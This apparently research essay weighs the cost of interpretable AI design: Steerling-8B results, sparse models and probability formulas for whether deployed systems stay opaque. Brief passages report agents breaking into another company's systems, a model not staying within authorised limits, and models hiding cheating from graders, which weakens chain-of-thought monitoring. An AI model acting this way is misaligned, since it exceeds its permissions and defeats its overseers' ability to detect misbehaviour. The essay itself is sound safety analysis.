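Guide Labs claims that its design reduces capability by only a small, constant amount. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) says its concept-bottleneck model performs "within range" of models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data. It also says that directly controlling the model's concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples.

To measure how much the concept module reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, varying the amount of computation by a factor of a thousand. The module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in their smallest models but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B, and they expect it to make up less than 1 percent in the largest models.

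Their results don't establish that the reduction in capability is constant. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with the module would eventually make better predictions than ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation for part of this: the module hinders the smallest models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, compared with the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models. That forecast was fairly good, but it doesn't show how Steerling-8B compares with an ordinary model of the same size and training.

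Steerling-8B's developers compared it with six models from other developers on seven benchmarks. It averaged 51.6, slightly above Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3). The other four models, including Llama 3 8B, scored between 60.0 and 67.3. All six took between 2 and 16 times as much computation to train, which makes Steerling's result respectable. Some of its weaknesses were unrelated to interpretability. For example, the team included too little mathematics and code in the training text and hid too much of each passage late in training.

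The model loses little capability, partly because the constraint is loose. Besides its labelled concepts and the unexplained remainder, it has concepts that it learned without labels, about three times as many as the labelled ones. On the company's own measure, the two kinds of concept together account for about 88 percent of each prediction. The team considered dropping the remainder but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this loss: a list of concepts rarely contains everything a task requires, so a model that must pass all its information through the list can do less.

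Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested Steerling-8B on 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action. The model detected 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size, detected 65, though its training to follow instructions may have helped.

They then tried to correct Steerling's mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. On the cases doctors wrote for the study, the most successful setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Changing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. The most successful setting turned the hazard concepts off, the opposite of what their labels would suggest.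 In the ordinary model, adding a direction associated with correct detections corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled only 4 of 65 correct answers.

This result comes from one medical task, and Basu and colleagues changed the concepts' activations directly, whereas Guide Labs had trained the model to respond to a signal added in earlier layers. But the company's own test of that method was also unimpressive. An AI judge rated the text on fluency and on how well it expressed a chosen concept. Steering scored 1.15 out of 2 after the extra training, while asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that training.

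An exact breakdown of the model's last step doesn't guarantee useful control over what it does. Steerling-8B shows that a model can be loosely constrained with little loss of capability, but not that it can be made legible with so little loss.

### Ways round the cost

If legible models are too expensive to use, researchers might still use them to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to an existing dense model with bridges, small learned functions that translate activations between the two before every layer. They trained the sparse model so that a computation could start in one model, finish in the other, and still give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

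They tested the bridges on two behaviours of a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they gave the model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then set one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, and used the bridge to translate that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line starting with "return" as if it started with "while" and so should end in a colon. A colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker.

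Even with bridges, someone still has to train a sparse model that can match the dense one. Gao and colleagues think doing this for everything a leading model does would be too expensive, so they suggest covering only a narrow but important area, such as deception or refusing requests.

Sheng and Fu showed that sparse training can work in a narrow area, though they did not use bridges. Their models for logical proofs had 416 million weights, of which the sparsest kept about 42 million. That is within the range where Gao and colleagues could still keep models interpretable. But proofs are much easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than deception is. To deceive someone, a model could use almost anything it has learned, so a sparse model of its deception might have to contain most of its other knowledge.

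Rewriting the dense model itself takes less compute. Yan and colleagues did this by replacing each matrix with two sparse ones. Suppose that three inputs each affect three outputs, which takes nine connections. If all the effects pass through one intermediate quantity, six connections are enough, three going in and three coming out. Real matrices rarely divide this neatly, so Yan and colleagues searched for the sparse pair that best reproduces the matrix's outputs on the model's actual activations.

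For a single matrix, this worked as well as training a replacement network and used less than 1 percent as much data. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but their only whole-model test was on GPT-2 Small. Rewriting a whole model is harder because small errors add up when every matrix changes. If the method works on whole large models, developers could train dense models as usual and make them legible afterward. They would still be trying to explain a finished model, which might not have a simple sparse form.

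The interpretability company Goodfire wants to influence training without restricting the model's form. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire hopes to use interpretability tools to see both changes and keep only the improvement in arithmetic. Simply blocking the unwanted change fails because the model learns to represent it another way, but the company reports that subtler methods have kept working so far.

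Using interpretability tools to guide training could sacrifice far less capability than sparsity, but it requires tools that can already interpret a dense model. A tool that guides training is also no longer an independent check on the result, so Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another.

### What developers have accepted

Developers have recently given up some speed for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

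The delay formula can also convert these decisions into cost factors, which puts them on the same scale as interpretable design. With fivefold annual growth, a two-week delay corresponds to a cost factor of about 1.06, and a full year's delay to a factor of 5. Accepting a pause therefore shows that a company is willing to pay a few percent more, or perhaps a few times more, but it doesn't show that the company would pay a hundred times more.

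OpenAI paused after its models had already misbehaved, while a developer who chooses a legible design has to accept its drawbacks before anything has gone wrong. A pause is also temporary and, unlike a legible design, doesn't make every later answer more expensive.

It is hard to imagine a company volunteering to pay this much. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 320 chips in about three weeks. At a hundred times the cost, a project of that size would need 32,000 chips for the same three weeks, and the resulting model would be less capable than several that anyone can download for free.

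Some buyers may care less about capability. A hospital might accept the performance of an older model in return for one it could check. Rudin's work suggests that it may not have to give up any accuracy when the data are tables of patient records. A research funder might pay for the legible GPT-3-level model that Leo Gao hopes to train.

Governments could also require every developer to build interpretable systems, so that no company lost ground to its rivals by doing so. Basu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice malfunctions. But their results suggest that a company could satisfy such rules with a model that displays its concepts but gives users no reliable way to correct it.

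### Readable reasoning

Developers have widely adopted one form of legibility, mainly because it improves performance. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before answering. This helps them solve hard problems, and people can read the steps for signs of bad behaviour. Since developers already use chain of thought for capability, the legibility adds almost no cost.

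A chain of thought is a weaker kind of legibility than a circuit because it is text the model produces, not a description of the model's weights. As Madsen and colleagues point out, it can give a plausible reason that has little to do with the computation behind the answer.

Developers can also make a model's chain of thought less informative by accident. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. Developers can avoid this pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the grader. The drawback is modest, since they only lose the ability to improve the reasoning directly.

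OpenAI said in September 2026 that it doesn't show its graders chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It still reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that reading the model's reasoning has become a less dependable way to catch misbehaviour.

One possible reason is that a more capable model can do more of its work without writing it down, though other changes in training could have had the same effect. If greater capability is the cause, readable reasoning will involve little trade-off only while models need it. After that, developers would again face a trade-off, because they would have to make their models write out steps that no longer help them.

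## How the cost should change the prior

It is tempting to reason that legible models are expensive, so capable AI systems will be opaque. Whether this follows depends on which of three claims is in dispute:

1. Some capable system could be legible.
2. The capable systems that companies deploy will be legible.
3. People can explain a given dense model that nobody designed to be legible.

The first claim is about what is possible, so a high cost doesn't refute it. Someone who says that a legible model would cost 1,000 times as much assumes that developers could build it. The claim would be in doubt if legible designs stopped working above some size, however much developers spent. Gao and colleagues failed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is therefore a bigger problem for the claim than their cost estimate.

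Cost affects the second claim most directly, because a company that deploys a legible model pays extra to train it and extra for every answer it gives. It affects the third claim only indirectly, because a dense model costs nothing extra to train. But researchers may want to learn from a legible model first, and the price limits how large it can be. They would pay for the legible model only once, however many dense models it helped them explain.

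The first claim could be true even if the other two are false. For example, a laboratory could build one legible system while companies everywhere use dense models that nobody can explain. To estimate whether the next deployed system will be opaque, we need to consider the second and third claims.

### Cost and adoption

Take one capable system that a company is going to deploy, and one purpose, such as diagnosing its most serious faults. Let

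- *p* be the chance that the system stays opaque if it is dense,
- *q* be the chance that its developers use a legible design, and
- *r* be the chance that such a design works at that scale, so that people can explain the finished system well enough for the purpose.

The system can end up opaque because it is dense and nobody manages to explain it, or because the developers use a legible design that fails. So

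P(opaque) = (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(1 − *r*)

Nobody has measured *p*, *q* or *r*, and every probability in this section is only an illustration. With *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.6, the results are:

| Chance of a legible design (*q*) | Dense and opaque | Legible design that fails | P(opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.02 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

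Someone who thought that a dense system had a 90 percent chance of being opaque should therefore lower the estimate to 87.5 percent if legible designs cost so much that developers use them 5 percent of the time. In this formula, a high cost limits how far interpretable design lowers the estimate, but never pushes it above 90 percent.

Each percentage point of adoption lowers the probability by *p* − (1 − *r*) points, which is half a point here. If *r* were 0.1, adoption would not change the probability, because the legible design would fail as often as a dense system stays opaque.

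Developers may also have to choose between a design that sacrifices little capability but probably won't work and one that sacrifices more but might. Suppose a loose constraint reduces capability so little that half of developers adopt it, but has only a 20 percent chance of making the system legible. The probability of opacity is then 0.85, only slightly better than the 0.875 for a strict design that works 60 percent of the time but that almost nobody uses. A small loss of capability is therefore encouraging only if the design still works.

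### Learning from models that nobody deploys

Legible models could also help people understand dense ones. Let *b* be the chance that lessons from legible models make an otherwise opaque dense model understandable. The formula becomes

P(opaque) = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*p* + *q*(1 − *r*)

With *q* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.1, the probability is about 0.79. The 10 percent chance of useful lessons lowers it by more than 8 points, while 5 percent adoption lowers it by 2.5. Developers would have to use legible designs about 22 percent of the time for adoption alone to give the same result. When legible designs are expensive, almost all deployed systems are dense, so anything that helps people explain dense systems applies to almost all of them.

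At least one member of the OpenAI team seems to see weight sparsity this way. The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says weight sparsity comes "at a terrible cost", and describes having to train a new, interpretable model as a downside the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

We have some evidence about how much could transfer. A legible model can be used to test interpretability tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They therefore knew exactly which neurons had produced each of a layer's outputs and could check whether a tool found them.

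Korznikov and colleagues compared two tools on one layer. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the layer's output from the output itself, while a *transcoder* learns to produce the output from the layer's input. Both had the right number of units and the right limit on how many could be active. For each real neuron, the researchers measured how closely each tool's best-matching unit agreed with what the neuron adds to the output, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder.

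This result from a legible model gives people who study dense models a reason to prefer transcoders. But even transcoders matched the neurons imperfectly, and the test used a tiny model and information about the right answer that nobody has for a dense model.

Dense models might also use the same mechanisms as sparse ones. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse models and dense models tend to predict the same tokens badly. Their errors correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random weights. However, some tokens are hard for any model to predict, so two models could make similar errors without using the same mechanisms.

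*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. It compares the connections that mattered most in a trained GPT-2 before and after further training to make its attention sparse. On two tasks, the overlap was limited but reliably above chance. Someone who understood the sparse version perfectly would therefore still misunderstand much of the original. The paper's aim was to reorganise the model's computation into simpler pathways while keeping its performance, so it doesn't treat the limited overlap as a failure. A company that deployed the reorganised model would be adopting a legible design, which would raise *q* and leave *b* unchanged.

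Finally, dense models may be easier to explain than people assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of dense language models describe their computations as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders do. They used those neurons to trace circuits without building a separate network. If this result holds up, it is a reason to lower *p*, whatever happens to interpretable design. It may not lower *p* by much, because sparse autoencoders have been disappointing and a short list of neurons can still give a false picture of the model.

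### Cost as evidence

A high cost of interpretable design discourages developers, and it is also evidence about why capable models are opaque. One hypothesis is that opacity is *intrinsic* to capability, so whatever makes a model capable also makes it hard to explain, however people build it. The other is that opacity is a *by-product* of ordinary training, and an equally capable model could be easier to understand.

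Suppose someone starts with odds of 3 to 1 that opacity is intrinsic, or 75 percent. To update the odds after an experiment, they multiply them by

probability of the result if opacity is intrinsic / probability of the result if it is a by-product

A high measured cost is more likely if opacity is intrinsic than if it is a by-product. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the odds that opacity is intrinsic double from 3:1 to 6:1, or about 86 percent. But Gao and colleagues also found that widening a sparse model, without adding nonzero weights, improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. This result is more likely if opacity is a by-product. If its probability is 0.6 in that case and 0.3 if opacity is intrinsic, the odds return to 3:1.

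Both updates are probably too large. The methods for training sparse models are new and inefficient, so researchers would probably have measured a high cost even if opacity were a by-product. If the probability of measuring a high cost in that case is 0.7 rather than 0.4, the first result raises the odds to only about 3.4 to 1.

The type of cost matters too. Chips handle scattered weights inefficiently, and this is probably the most permanent part of the cost, so it is very relevant to adoption. But it is very weak evidence that opacity is intrinsic, because the inefficiency comes from moving numbers around a chip and would be the same even if sparse models were perfectly legible at every size.

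A better measure for this question would be how much capability a model loses for a given number of nonzero weights, since those are the weights a reader has to follow. By that measure, sparsity seems to reduce capability much less, because the wider models improved without more nonzero weights.

The second update has a different weakness because it relies on small models. People who think opacity is intrinsic are mainly worried about highly capable systems. They have little reason to expect trouble in a model that closes quotation marks in Python, so the improvement with width should not surprise them much. If they would have given that improvement a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.3, it is little evidence against their view.

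With both corrections, the odds are 3 × 0.8/0.7 × 0.5/0.6, or about 2.9 to 1. This is almost the same as before, but in the first calculation two informative results cancelled out, while in the corrected one neither result was very informative. The corrected version therefore leaves more room for a larger experiment to change people's minds.

Korznikov and colleagues provide a little more evidence for the by-product hypothesis. They trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of their legible layers, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the legible neurons. The smaller layer did roughly the same computation in a compressed form that people couldn't read, as the hypothesis predicts, but this evidence again comes only from a model of children's stories.

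The odds that opacity is intrinsic affect the probability that a deployed system is opaque mainly through *r*, the chance that a legible design works. Suppose that chance is 50 percent if opacity is intrinsic and 90 percent if it is a by-product. A legible design could still work in the first case because opacity might be intrinsic only to some degree, leaving the system readable enough for a modest purpose. At odds of 3 to 1, *r* is 0.6, as in the earlier examples. At 6 to 1, it falls to about 0.56. If developers use legible designs 5 percent of the time and nothing transfers to dense models, the probability of opacity rises only from 0.875 to 0.877. Whether opacity is intrinsic is an important scientific question, but the answer has little effect on deployed systems if almost nobody uses legible designs.

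### Choosing the reference class

The starting value of *p* also needs a justification. An obvious one is the record of similar cases, but the value it gives depends on which cases count as similar. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem* and usually raise it against people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations have versions of it, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. If he is right, calling 0.9 a personal judgement doesn't avoid the problem.

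*Model Combination and Adjustment* describes how debates about unfamiliar events turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class. It recommends weighting several classes by relevance, then adjusting the result for known details of the case. For example, someone might estimate that 97 percent of systems like brains and ecosystems, and 88 percent of dense networks, are opaque for the chosen purpose. With a quarter of the weight on the first class and three-quarters on the second, *p* is about 0.9.

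The essay also says that an outside view works best when the cases in the class have similar causes to the case at hand. This favours the dense networks as a reference class, because ordinary training produced them too. It is also a reason not to use one class for every future AI system. The formula separates dense systems from legibly designed ones, so each number can have its own class. For *r*, the class is past attempts to build legible systems, from random forests to weight-sparse transformers. For *q*, it is the record of developers accepting expensive safety measures.

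Someone still has to decide what belongs in each class, and a comment on *outside view as the main debiasing technique* points out that this first requires an inside view of the case. Dense networks are a clear example. People make them, so they could go in a class with microprocessors. Keeping them out depends on the causal argument about what restricted each system's form as it developed. Someone who rejects that argument will get a different outside view.

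A reference class can also be too poor to use. *Multitudinous outside views* criticizes people for relying on reference classes that don't work well just because they can't find a better one. The class for *r* is almost that poor, since nearly all the legible language models so far are either small or only loosely constrained. This is a good reason to be very unsure about *r*, but not to conclude that it must be low.

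*Model Combination and Adjustment* uses Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson to illustrate an old disagreement about what to do in such cases. Yudkowsky thinks outside views fail when the underlying causes are new, so he recommends thinking about the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions. Hanson thinks it is too easy to invent theories about unfamiliar things, so people should rely on concepts that have proved useful on familiar ones.

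Hanson's advice suggests caution about *r*, because interpretable design has proved useful for predicting arrests from a few columns of data, but not yet for highly capable systems. Yudkowsky's advice suggests suspicion of a figure like 0.875, because he has complained that forecasts from a single reference class are often more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. It is fairer to use ranges in the formula. If *p* is between 0.7 and 0.95, *q* between 0.01 and 0.2, *r* between 0.2 and 0.8, and *b* between 0 and 0.3, the probability of opacity could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.95. The formula is more useful for finding which number matters most than for forecasting.

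The history of computer chips shows how hard it is to adjust an outside view by the right amount. For decades, chips got steadily faster at carrying out instructions one after another, even as engineers changed the underlying technology. An outside view suggested that this would continue, but an inside view based on energy and heat suggested that it would stop in about 2005, and it stopped in 2004.

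This seems to have been only a partial success for the inside view. A commenter who later checked the industry's official forecasts found that engineers had identified the main physical problems, and roughly when they would become serious, well in advance. But the commenter found nobody who had said that progress would stop, only people who said it might, and the industry's targets for chip speed stayed far too high for years. Similarly, the idea that developers can shape a network to be legible describes a real cause that the record of dense networks leaves out, but not how large its effect will be.

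An outside view can also correct people's forecasts directly. In an example from *Gears Level & Policy Level*, people improve their planning for deadlines by comparing when they usually finish with when they usually expect to finish. The five disappointing methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott list may be most useful for this kind of correction. None of them tested a legible design, but in each case researchers expected more from a new interpretability method than they got. Anyone who bases *r* or *b* on researchers' hopes should probably lower it, though not by too much, because critics chose the examples.

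### Errors to avoid

The formulas make some common mistakes easier to see, such as citing a legible toy model as evidence about deployed systems. Korznikov and colleagues asked a language model to describe neurons from the passages that activated them, then use each description to pick out new passages. It was right 87 percent of the time for their sparse model and 61 percent for an equally good dense one; guessing would score 50 percent. For 14 of 15 further predictions, they also found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that nearly reproduced the model's answer.

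These are good results, and they support the claim that a model capable of writing children's stories can be legible. They are weak evidence about *r* for a much more capable system, and no evidence that developers will use the design. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that highly sparse transformers may not have to lose performance, but experiments on five-layer models can't establish that for large ones.

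Even for a small model, a readable circuit may be weaker evidence than it looks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which reports the replication with simple stories, cites earlier work in which networks with random weights did well at vision tasks after being pruned by similar methods. Those networks had learned nothing, so the search must have created the ability it seemed to find. If a search is nearly as likely to produce a small circuit when the model doesn't use it as when it does, finding one should hardly change the estimate of *r*.

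Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and treat a high cost as proof that legible systems are impossible. When Gao and colleagues rule out building a leading model with their method, they are predicting only what people can afford. A high cost would prove impossibility only if it could not occur when opacity is a by-product. But because today's methods are immature, a high cost had a good chance of occurring whether opacity is a by-product or unavoidable.

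A reader can also easily count one result several times. The cost of sparse models can properly affect both *q* and the odds that opacity is intrinsic, because these are different questions, but it should count only once for each. The paper by Gao and colleagues, their forum announcement, the short post about kinds of sparsity and the review by Barez and colleagues all report a high cost, but all four rely on the same experiments. If a reader doubled the odds for each source, 3 to 1 would become 48 to 1 when it should be at most 6 to 1.

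Adoption can also lead to double counting. Someone might lower *q* because sparse models need so much computation, then lower it again because the researchers don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. The computation is the reason they don't expect it, so the second adjustment counts it again.

The last mistake is to change the standard of understanding partway through. Suppose that half of developers use a legible design, and compare a strict purpose with a modest one:

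| Purpose | *p* | *r* | P(opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a hidden goal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Predicting one kind of mistake | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| *p* from the strict purpose, *r* from the modest one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The last row doesn't answer any question, but people can easily arrive at it by saying nobody can rule out hidden goals in a dense model, then citing the circuit that predicted bracket mistakes as proof that sparse models are different. Sceptics sometimes do the reverse, judging legible designs by whether people understand everything about them, then claiming the designs are useless for any purpose.

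### How each side might fill in the numbers

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott write of mechanistic interpretability that "from a strategy perspective, we should assume it will not work out". This is advice about planning, and someone could follow it while still giving success a 20 percent chance, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's view of the record suggests a high *p* and a low *b*, at least for purposes that need a detailed account of a model's parts.

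The numbers below are guesses at how people with different views might answer if the purpose were to diagnose a system's most serious faults. No one has endorsed them.

| View | *p* | *q* | *r* | *b* | P(opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability brings opacity with it | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Developers can and will design for legibility | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Legible models are too dear to deploy but good to learn from | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
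| Full access to dense models will be enough | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

Someone who expects little from interpretable design would give the lowest estimate. Amodei's bet that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in advanced models is closest to this view. People who hold the second view, that legibility requires deliberate design, should give a much higher estimate, because they should expect dense models to stay opaque and most developers would still be building them.

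To see which disagreement matters most, start with the sceptic in the first row and change one number at a time to the most optimistic value in the table:

- Changing *p* to 0.4 lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.40.
- Changing *b* to 0.3 lowers it to 0.67.
- Changing *q* to 0.3 lowers it to 0.89.
- Changing *r* to 0.8 lowers it to 0.91.

Convincing the sceptic that sparse designs work at scale would hardly change the estimate on its own, because the sceptic still expects almost nobody to use them. Changing *q* and *r* together lowers the estimate to 0.71, a much larger drop than the two separate changes combined. In practice *r* probably also affects *b*, since people can't learn much from a supposedly legible model that they don't understand.

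The two sides may also interpret the same experiment differently. Suppose the sceptic starts with odds of 9 to 1 that opacity is intrinsic, and a defender of interpretable design starts with even odds. The sceptic thinks a high cost is three times as likely if opacity is intrinsic, and expects small models to improve with width on either hypothesis. The defender thinks immature methods explain the cost but is impressed by the improvement:

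| | Sceptic | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability that opacity is intrinsic | 90% | 50% |
| Likelihoods of a high cost (intrinsic, by-product) | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Likelihoods of improvement with width | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6 |
| Final probability that opacity is intrinsic | 96% | 36% |

They end up further apart after seeing the same two results, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. To move closer, they would need to agree on how to interpret an experiment's possible results before seeing them. For example, they might agree that after a few more years of engineering, a legible model at the level of GPT-3 has a 50 percent chance of costing less than ten times as much as a dense one if opacity is a by-product, but only a 10 percent chance if it is intrinsic. If the cost fell that far, the sceptic's probability that opacity is intrinsic would drop from 96 percent to about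 82, and the defender's from 36 percent to about 10.
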